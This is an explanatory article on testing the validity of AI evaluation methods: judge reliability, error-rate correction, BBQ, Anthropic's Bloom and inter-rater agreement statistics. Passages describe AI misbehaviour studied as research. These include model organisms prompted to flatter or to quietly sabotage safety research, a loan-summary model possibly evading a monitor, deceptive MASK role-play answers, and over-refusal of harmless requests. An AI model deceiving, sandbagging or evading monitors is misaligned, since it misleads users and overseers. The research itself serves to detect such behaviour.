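# How to test whether an AI evaluation method is valid

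## What an evaluation instrument is and what makes it valid

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test language models for failures such as flattering users, inventing facts, treating social groups unequally or helping with dangerous requests. Testers can't observe these tendencies directly, so they have to build a procedure that draws out some behaviour and turns it into a number. An evaluation instrument is that whole procedure: the scenarios, the way of eliciting a response, the scoring rule, the judge (a language model that scores or labels another model's outputs) and the cut-off. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring metric, is one common kind of instrument.

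An instrument is valid if it measures the property its developers say it measures. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s because they too study properties that nobody observes directly, such as intelligence and depression. AI researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

### From a definition to a reported rate

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a team wants to report how often a chatbot does this.

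The team first defines the chatbot as sycophantic if it drops a correct answer after the user objects without giving a reason. This definition is workable but narrow. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan would pass, because it has not dropped a correct answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating chatbot conversations, distinguishes three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), and the team's definition concerns only the first. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of studies that quantify the behaviour, identifies five measurement approaches based on different conceptions of it, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

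Next, the team writes 100 factual questions for the scenarios. When the chatbot answers one correctly, the user replies, "Are you sure? I think that's wrong." If the chatbot only guessed the right answer, changing it may reflect uncertainty rather than flattery. If all the questions are school trivia, the result is weak evidence about flattery in medical or personal advice.

The settings used to elicit responses can matter more than one might expect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that several benchmarks came with a limit of 25 tokens (word fragments) per answer, so models that began with an explanation were cut off before they reached the answer. The same study also found a broken scoring rule. The bAbI benchmark includes questions about the route from one room to another, and the prompt allows only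 one word, but the answers in the key have two ("west north"). Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52 of these questions.

The team then asks a judge to rate each response from 0 to 10 for how far it gives in to the user, but the judge may rate something else. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents such a case in a system of several cooperating model agents. The judge was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but it counted any statement incompatible with the truth, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. The labels of three better judges reproduced the error under the original scoring. The error also varied with the experimental condition, so it biased the comparison instead of merely adding noise. The sycophancy team could have the same problem with a response such as "You suggest Lyon, but the capital is Paris",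 which repeats the user's wrong answer in order to reject it.

A cut-off determines which ratings count as sycophantic. Suppose the team sets it at 6 and finds that 30 of 100 responses are sycophantic, 18 of them rated exactly 6. Raising the cut-off to 7 lowers the rate from 30% to 12%, though the chatbot has not changed. This is one reason for pre-registration, which means making a dated record of such decisions before anyone sees the data.

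The team's published result is "30% sycophantic". This figure comes from 100 conversations, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 40%. That interval doesn't account for mistakes in the definition, the scenarios or the judging.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when the same judge scores the same responses twice. Validity is the degree to which the result supports a claim about the property in question. An instrument needs some reliability to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough. For example, a judge that always prefers the first of two responses gives the same verdicts on every run, but those verdicts contain no information about the responses.

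Milder versions of this judge exist. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a preprint covering 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, measured how stable verdicts were across runs. It also measured position bias, which is how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 but position biases of 0.192 and 0.125. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a neutral judge would choose each position half the time. A bias of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time. The high reliability is less impressive because all runs used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

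A judge's verdicts can even be stable because it is insensitive to the property it is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, another preprint, argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the property alone and change it when a small edit alters the property. They tested seven judges in four domains, with human annotators deciding which way each verdict should move. The judges with high stability averaged 0.945 on the first requirement and 0.319 on the second, so a study that checked only stability would have passed them all. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), research on language-model judges has examined test–retest reliability extensively but construct validity rather little.

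### Kinds of validity

Construct validity, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955, is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is a property that researchers infer rather than observe, such as anxiety or sycophancy. Several narrower kinds of validity each supply part of the evidence for construct validity.

*Content validity* is the extent to which the scenarios cover every important aspect of the property. The "Are you sure?" test has low content validity because it leaves out flattery.

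*Convergent validity* means that scores agree with those from other instruments for the same property. *Discriminant validity* means that the instrument does not also measure a different property. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the two together in 1959, with a design in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Two measures of one trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ. If measures of different traits correlate because both are questionnaires, the method is affecting the scores. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a tool for diagnosing depression that picks out people with anxiety instead. Because the two conditions often occur together, the tool can look accurate even though patients may get the wrong treatment.

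*Criterion validity* is agreement with an outside standard, such as the verdicts of human raters. It can be no better than that standard. Coston describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to detect benefit fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as the proxy, which included honest mistakes. High accuracy against that label would not have exposed the problem. Human votes on chatbot answers are also an imperfect standard. Chen and colleagues report that predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between responses. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often without considering what the answers say.

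*Known-groups validity* requires that cases known to have the property score higher than cases known to lack it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* passed such a test: a chatbot prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher than a low-sycophancy one. A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately prompt or train to show a known failure.

Discriminant validity is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well an instrument's scores separate cases with the failure from cases without it. For example, a sycophancy test that really measures warmth would separate a gushing, sycophantic chatbot from a cold, honest one almost perfectly. But it would lack discriminant validity, because it would also flag a chatbot that is warm and honest. This is a realistic worry, since scores on the Social Sycophancy Scale rise with perceived empathy and agreeableness. Finding out how much of the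 score is due to warmth requires test cases that are warm but not sycophantic.

### True-positive and false-positive rates

To find out how often an instrument errs, a team needs reference labels, which are the answers the team treats as true. Suppose human raters label 200 conversations, 80 as sycophantic and 120 as not, and the instrument then scores the same conversations.

| Reference label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
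|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophantic | 64 (true positives) | 16 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Not sycophantic | 12 (false positives) | 108 (true negatives) | 120 |

The true-positive rate is the share of failing cases that the instrument flags, here 64/80 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of non-failing cases that it flags, here 12/120 = 0.10. Raising the cut-off lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, summarises performance over all cut-offs. "Positive" means "shows the failure" here, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), but other authors count a correct response as the positive case, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

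These two rates determine how far a published figure strays from the truth. On average, by a relation that *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses to adjust failure thresholds,

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

If a chatbot is sycophantic in 5% of conversations, the instrument above will give a rate of 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 13.5%, which overstates the problem. In 1,000 conversations, it flags 40 of the 50 sycophantic ones and 95 of the 950 others, so about 70% of its flags are false. If a new version of the chatbot is twice as sycophantic, at 10%, the measured rate rises only to 17%, which understates the change.

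Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the numbers in the table, the instrument overstates any rate below one third and understates any rate above it. They recommend an old correction from medical screening, which solves the equation for the true rate: (0.135 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.05. The correction works only if the instrument makes errors at the same rates on the new conversations as on the 200 with reference labels. It also cannot fix a bad definition, so if the human raters mistook warmth for sycophancy, the corrected figure would accurately estimate the rate of warmth instead.

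### Validity in published benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark developers address validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark. They coded each article for the phenomenon it addressed, the task, the metric and the claims.

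Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a stated, widely agreed definition. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, a generous count that includes articles suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the first step towards convergent validity. These percentages are approximate because reviewers did not always agree on the coding. On the 46 articles that two people read, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

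Bean and colleagues examined what authors wrote, while Desai and colleagues, in a preprint of September 2026, analyzed benchmark scores. Adapting Campbell and Fiske's approach, they grouped benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, ranked 53 models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings reflected how well models followed an answer format, which left 48 benchmarks.

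Benchmarks for the same capability agreed with one another much better than benchmarks for the same safety concept, with correlations 0.29 higher on average. Correlations among benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias were often close to zero or negative. However, benchmarks for different capabilities agreed as strongly as those for the same one, so their rankings provided no evidence that "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate things. The rankings did distinguish refusal of harmful requests from avoidance of over-refusal, with a correlation of −0.42 between the two, as one would expect if cautious models also turn down harmless requests.

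Sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge) predicted the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to detect this kind of method effect.

Low agreement between benchmarks does not show that any one of them is invalid. As Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may be several properties under one name, so two valid benchmarks could rank models differently. High agreement is also ambiguous, because benchmarks may agree only because their scores all depend on model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that model size predicts scores so strongly that statistical estimates of "capabilities" can end up measuring size instead. Desai and colleagues did not remove such a general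 factor from their correlations.

### The case of BBQ

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is one instrument with these problems. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), it has 58,492 questions, each with three options: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't give enough information to answer, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds the missing information. BBQ reports accuracy on both versions and two bias scores, which show whether answers lean toward or against the stereotype.

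In one ambiguous item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. Consider 100 items like it and two hypothetical models. The first associates strength with men and would show this bias when writing a job reference, but it recognises this type of trick question and always chooses "unknown", so its accuracy is 100%. The second has no such association but makes careless reading errors. On 40 items it guesses a name, John 20 times and Maria 20 times, so its accuracy is 60%. Ranking by accuracy therefore puts the biased model above the unbiased one. The bias score corrects only half of this problem. It is zero for the careless model, whose errors favour neither sex, but it is also zero for the biased model, because that model made no errors.

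Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that this result was easy to get, but an over-refusal benchmark in the same test still correlated clearly more strongly with benchmarks for its own concept. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks prompt by prompt, gives the example of a BBQ question about a grandson and a grandfather booking an Uber, which tests for age bias but also requires the model to keep track of who is who.

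The evidence that a biased model can pass a bias test is less direct. *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025) rewrote BBQ so that names, traits and cultural cues imply group membership instead of stating it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 7% in the worst category, sexual orientation. This could happen if explicit labels prompt the model to avoid biased answers, but implied membership may also make the questions harder to read.

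Developers nonetheless rely on the accuracy figure. Desai and colleagues compiled a list of eleven recent model releases, in which BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

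## Where the known answers come from

Testers cannot tell whether an evaluation method's scores are right from the scores alone. They have to run the method on cases where they already know the answer from another source, and check whether the results match.

These reference labels mostly come from two sources. Testers can create the failure themselves, usually by instructing or training a model to misbehave, so they know the answer because they made the case. They can also ask people to read the responses and label them. Failures created on purpose may not resemble natural ones, and human labelers disagree with each other, so the labels need checking too.

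### Bloom and its ten model organisms

Bloom is an open-source tool for generating behavioural tests, released in December 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The user supplies a "seed", a file with a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts and settings. The tool then works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and describes how the behaviour would appear. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation). In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and any software tools while the target model responds. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model summarises the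 whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. It does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated user keeps trying to draw the behaviour out until it succeeds or runs out of turns.

Nobody knows the true rate for any target model, so Gupta and colleagues ran a known-groups test. They took ten "quirks" from earlier Anthropic work on automated auditing, including flattery, deferring to users, treating inanimate objects as morally important, growing peppier during a conversation, and secretly doing poor work on safety research. For each quirk, they made a model organism by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a system prompt that described the behaviour, and they used the same model without that prompt as the baseline. If they already knew that Sonnet 4 had the quirk, they used Sonnet 3.7 instead. They hid the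 quirk prompt from both the simulated user and the judge. They ran 50 conversations with each model, three times with example transcripts in the seed and three times without, for about 6,000 conversations in all.

Bloom scored the model organism clearly higher than its baseline on nine of the ten quirks, and the example transcripts made no noticeable difference. The tenth quirk, self-promotion, showed no clear gap. This could have meant that Bloom was insensitive to it, so Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts. The baseline did promote itself about as often as the model organism, so it didn't provide the negative cases it was supposed to for this quirk.

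The positive cases did not all show the intended behavior either. According to a summary that Bloom generated, the model organism for "contextual optimism" scored 7 to 9 in only 24% of its conversations and 1 to 3 in 60%. A quirk prompt makes a model more likely to misbehave, but it does not determine what the model does in a particular conversation. A team that counted every conversation with this model organism as a failing case would calculate a true-positive rate of 24%, even if the judge had scored every transcript correctly. Model organisms therefore support comparisons between two groups of conversations better than they support error rates for single conversations.

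The result also depends on every part of the evaluation setup. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and judge fixed and changed only the model that simulated the user. On the pep quirk, the average scores of the model organism and the baseline differed by about 6 points with most simulated users, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A team that validated Bloom with one simulated user and then switched to another would be using an untested version of the evaluation.

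The design is also somewhat circular. Gupta and colleagues used the same description of each behaviour to prompt the model organism and to seed the test. The experiment shows that Bloom can find a behaviour, as that text describes it, in a model instructed to display it. If the description of flattery left out an important kind, so would the model organism and the test, and the test would still separate the two groups.

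### Bloom's human check

The model organisms tested the whole pipeline. To test the judge by itself, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models (12 according to the appendix). They used the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scorers rank the same items. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.75.

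These values are not very precise because they come from only 40 transcripts. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues also note that during development they repeatedly refined the judge's prompts in response to these two models' errors, which probably helps explain why the two scored highest. The prompts were not tuned to the other nine judges' errors, so the comparison between judges is not fair. The figure of 0.86 is less suspect as an estimate for Opus 4.1 with these prompts, because the hand-labelling took place after the prompts were final, but choosing the best of 11 judges on the same 40 transcripts biases the top score slightly upward.

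A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether two sets of scores fall on the same side of the cut-off. Suppose people score five transcripts 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2, and a judge scores them 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. But with a cut-off of 7, the elicitation rate is 60% by the human scores and 0% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by grouping scores as low (1–3), medium (4–6) or high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently on the low and high groups. In a few cases one chose "low" and the other "high", but these showed no systematic pattern. Some involved very technical transcripts and others borderline behaviour.

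### The trouble with labelling deception

A reader can usually see flattery in a transcript, but deception is harder to identify because it depends on what the deceiver believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector, because they cannot confidently label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

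Strategic deception can be hard to distinguish from reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Finding out would require seeing how the dog behaves when the owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably reacting to a trigger, not trying to make Alice believe something. They discuss a harder case, in which training rewarded a model for favouring certain nationalities when it summarised loan applications, but penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model ended up describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to evade the monitor or just a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues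 lean towards habit but say it would take further investigation to tell.

Role-play also makes it hard to decide whether a model's answer is deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The agent knows of an incident at the facility, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, in a reply full of stage directions about the agent's posture and gaze. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character's lines, as a novelist does, without deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such system prompts in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the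 MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have suggested a test to the models, but the stage directions appeared without any such question.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini claimed to be Qwen. It mostly kept to this claim after being told that it could stop role-playing, whereas the same message almost always made it drop a MASK character. The message also made it drop the Qwen identity if the original prompt had said "pretend". Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt without "pretend" changed the model's belief about itself, so its answer was honest though false. Someone who labelled the case by comparing the answer with Gemini's usual statements about itself would have called it deception.

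Labelling rules can miss a lie even when the prompt contains all the facts. In another MASK scenario, the staff of a church know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model admitted that they were, but invented a pest-control company and a reassurance that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK labelled the reply honest because it checks only whether the reply contradicts one chosen statement, here that the staff know about the rodents. A language model that read the whole transcript labelled the reply a lie, and when Smith and colleagues reviewed such disagreements by hand, they often agreed with the language model. They note that such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, comparing the overall honesty of different models.

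### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds and think that none of them fully solves the problem.

Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Known falsehoods are easier to elicit, and every lie includes one. But researchers would still have to determine what the model believes, so they can tell known falsehoods from mistakes, and decide whether role-play counts.

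Researchers could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is generally clear. But this method labels every deception the model did not write down as "honest". A detector that only recognised talk about deception would then score very well, and the test could not show that it misses the rest.

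Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can produce model organisms that lie. Smith and colleagues had high hopes for this method at first, but now think ordinary fine-tuning may teach only a reflex. A more elaborate version trains the model on invented documents in which a false claim is true, in the hope that the model will believe it. This works for only some claims, so researchers have to verify the belief as they would for any model. That is even harder if they have also trained the model to hide the belief.

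Researchers could study deception "in the wild", such as an agent cheating on a programming task. Actions are better evidence of belief than words, since an agent's actions may contradict what it has said. But actions also have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

Researchers could instead hope that detectors built on simple cases will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might happen, but they object that nobody could demonstrate it without strategic cases to test on.

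They also propose a design that doesn't require labeling individual lies. Two equally capable players compete at a game in which lying helps players win, and one of them gets the detector. Without it, each should win half the time, so if the player with the detector wins more often, that is evidence that it works. The games would need to vary, because in a game with secret roles, such as Werewolf, a detector might merely identify the werewolves.

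### What artificial positives are good for

These objections apply to instruments meant to measure intent. Many failures can be measured without inferring intent, and Smith and colleagues themselves say that sycophancy is easy to measure from behaviour. If a team defines sycophancy as dropping a correct answer under pressure, it can check whether a model organism did so, regardless of what the model believed.

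Detecting a blatant failure is also a useful minimum test. An evaluation that cannot detect a model instructed to flatter everyone is unlikely to detect one that flatters occasionally. Passing is much weaker evidence that the evaluation can detect occasional flattery, since it shows only that the evaluation can detect a strong form of the behaviour.

Model organisms can also produce hundreds of failing cases, whereas ordinary conversations may contain too few to estimate an instrument's true-positive rate precisely. Suppose a team collects 100 ordinary conversations and finds three failures, two of which its instrument flags. The estimated true-positive rate is 67%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 99%. With the 80 failing cases in the earlier example, of which the instrument flagged 64, the interval is about 70% to 87%. The confidence intervals that Lee and colleagues propose for a corrected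 failure rate account for this uncertainty, so they are also wider when there are few labelled failures.

Testers can also build a failing transcript instead of a failing model. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers mainly from Yale University and IBM Research started with transcripts from research agents, which are models that search for sources, reason about them and write a report. A language model then inserted one specified error at one point in a transcript and left the rest unchanged. Two people checked every pair of original and altered transcripts to make sure that the altered version contained the error, the original did not, and no other serious error had been introduced. This produced 472 pairs, covering errors in reasoning, tool use and the final report.

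A judge succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best judge did this on 45.7% of the reasoning pairs, 54.5% of the tool-use pairs and 47.5% of the report pairs. These results are poor, but a score near 50% doesn't mean that a judge was guessing, because ties count as failures. A judge that always gives both versions the same score gets 0%, which is what Qwen3-32B got on the reasoning pairs. Many of the judges' failures may have been ties in which the judge overlooked the change.

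Planted errors avoid the question of intent because the label describes the text. They also provide a known answer for each transcript, which Bloom's model organisms do not. However, errors written by a language model may differ from those that agents make on their own. To reduce this risk, the researchers compared their list of error types with naturally occurring failures, but examples of a realistic error type can still be unrealistic.

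### How far human labellers agree

The two people who checked the REFLECT pairs scored 0.86 on kappa, a measure of agreement. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, can mislead when one label is rare, as it is for most safety failures.

Suppose two raters read the same 100 responses and each flags three as harmful, but they never flag the same one. Their raw agreement is 0.94 because they agree on the 94 responses that neither flagged, even though they disagree on all six that one of them flagged.

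Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that would arise by luck:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

They differ in how they define chance agreement. For Cohen's kappa, it is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, but at their own overall rate. Two such raters would both flag a response with probability 0.03 × 0.03 and both pass it with probability 0.97 × 0.97, so chance agreement is 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.9418)/(1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Scott's pi instead uses one underlying rate for both raters. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains, this is the only difference between the two formulas. Here they give the same answer because both raters flagged three responses.

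Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, assumes instead that raters guess on only some of the items and that each guess is a coin toss, so half of the guesses agree by chance. It estimates the share of guesses from how evenly the labels are split. If π is the average rate of flagging, this share is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when almost all the labels are the same. Here π is 0.03, so the share is 4 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.1164, and chance agreement is half of that, or 0.0582. With an observed agreement of 0.94, AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582)/(1 − 0.0582), or about 0.94.

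So the same 100 pairs of labels yield −0.03 or 0.94. The table shows the results when the raters still flag three responses each but flag some of the same ones.

| Responses that both raters flagged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AC1 hardly changes between raters who never agree on which responses are harmful and raters who always do, which is a serious defect for anyone who needs reference labels for harmful responses. Kappa does change, but when each rater flags only three responses, a single shared flag moves it by about a third of its range, so it is mostly noise.

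Gwet objects that kappa's chance term can approach 1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses that he co-wrote, argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, the value for pure coin tossing. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases when diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. Kappa for these pairs ranged from 0.565 to 1, and AC1 from 0.757 to 1. If clinicians agree mostly by recognising that patients do not have the disorder, their agreement is a real achievement, but it adds little to kappa. This objection is reasonable when both labels matter equally, but weaker when a team wants to know whether people can identify the rare failure.

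Kappa and AC1 also need to be interpreted separately. Researchers often describe kappa using Landis and Koch's bands, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the bands were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1. On those bands, the two raters above, with an AC1 of 0.94, would have "almost perfect" agreement.

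The simplest remedy is to print the full table of agreements and disagreements, from which a reader can calculate any coefficient. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend this in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, and also ask researchers to report how they treated items that a judge declined to assess. Suppose a judge declines 20 of 100 items and agrees with the human label on 72 of the other 80. Its agreement is 90% if the researchers drop the 20 items and 72% if they count them as errors. A team can also select its items so that about half are failures. Raters who agree on 94 of 100 evenly split items have a kappa and an AC1 of 0.88, so the choice of coefficient no longer matters. The selection must not rely on the instrument under test, or the set will lack the failures that the instrument misses.

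Some recent safety studies follow at least part of this advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures, because on some questions nearly all the labels were "no". Breaking results down by criterion also helps, because an average can hide a weak criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) concerns replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa between the human consensus and each of three judges was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, an average of 0.66. On single criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or fails to refer the user to help, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

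Agreement can be low even among careful raters, because a rubric may allow more than one reasonable reading, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls rating indeterminacy. If a chatbot corrects a user's mistake but surrounds the correction with excessive praise, a rater might accept both "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic". Most labelling tasks require raters to pick one, and researchers then combine the choices into one "gold" label, so a judge that gives the other acceptable answer is marked wrong.

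### When judges agree with one another

Several judges can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is not a safe substitute for human labels, even though those are slow and expensive to collect. In the earlier example, three better judges repeated the mistake of the judge that counted reports of teammates' errors as hallucinations. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of problem on a larger scale when it compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but their agreement with people reached only 58% to 66% of that level. Most of the gap disappeared on the one criterion that had a verifiable answer. Combining judges did not help with the subjective criteria, because the combined score moved towards what the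 judges had in common.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, an unreviewed preprint from October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether trying to make AI judges agree with each other would also bring their judgments closer to people's. They used three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as judges. The data came from SummEval (news summaries with expert ratings), a set of medical conversations from HealthBench with physicians' verdicts, and USR (dialogues with ratings from human annotators).

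Han and Kim first split the scoring guidelines into 75 separate clauses. The judges applied every clause to a development sample, and Han and Kim measured how often each pair of judges disagreed. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the 23 most disputed clauses, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human labels. In a separate version, the same editor rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest. This control was necessary because almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement.

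Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and criteria under a version-control tag before the evaluation, but did not use an outside registry. They measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient for any number of raters, and required it to rise by at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero. Their measure of agreement with people depended on the dataset. For SummEval they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two scorers rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties.

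| Change after rewriting the disputed clauses (95% interval) | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement among judges, against the original guideline | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Agreement among judges, against the random edits | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, against the original guideline | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

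On SummEval, the judges came to agree more with one another, and the random edits did not have this effect. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, no comparison met the criteria. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench looks significant from its interval, but it is not significant after correction for the nine comparisons Han and Kim had planned.

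The positive finding therefore rests on 320 summaries of about 20 news articles, all from one dataset. Han and Kim did not test for equivalence, so they cannot claim that agreement with the experts stayed the same. The interval is consistent with a gain of about 0.02 in tau, from a starting value of 0.50. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor changed only five of its 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the items. Three of the judges also come from the same family as the editor, which may have made them more likely to interpret its wording the same way.

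The result still has a plausible explanation. When a clause has two readings, the editor can make it clearer by choosing either one, but the judges' disagreements don't show which reading the human raters had in mind. On all three datasets, the random edits left the judges slightly closer to the human raters than the targeted edits did, though none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

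## Discrimination metrics and what they leave out

Once a team has reference labels, it can measure its instrument's discrimination with several metrics. Each measures something different, so an instrument can score well on one and still be nearly useless for the team's purpose.

### AUROC as a count over pairs

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose a judge gives four failing responses the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five sound responses the scores 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one failing and one sound response. The 9 is higher than all five sound scores, the 7 and the 6 are each higher than four, and the 3 is higher than two. The failing response scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

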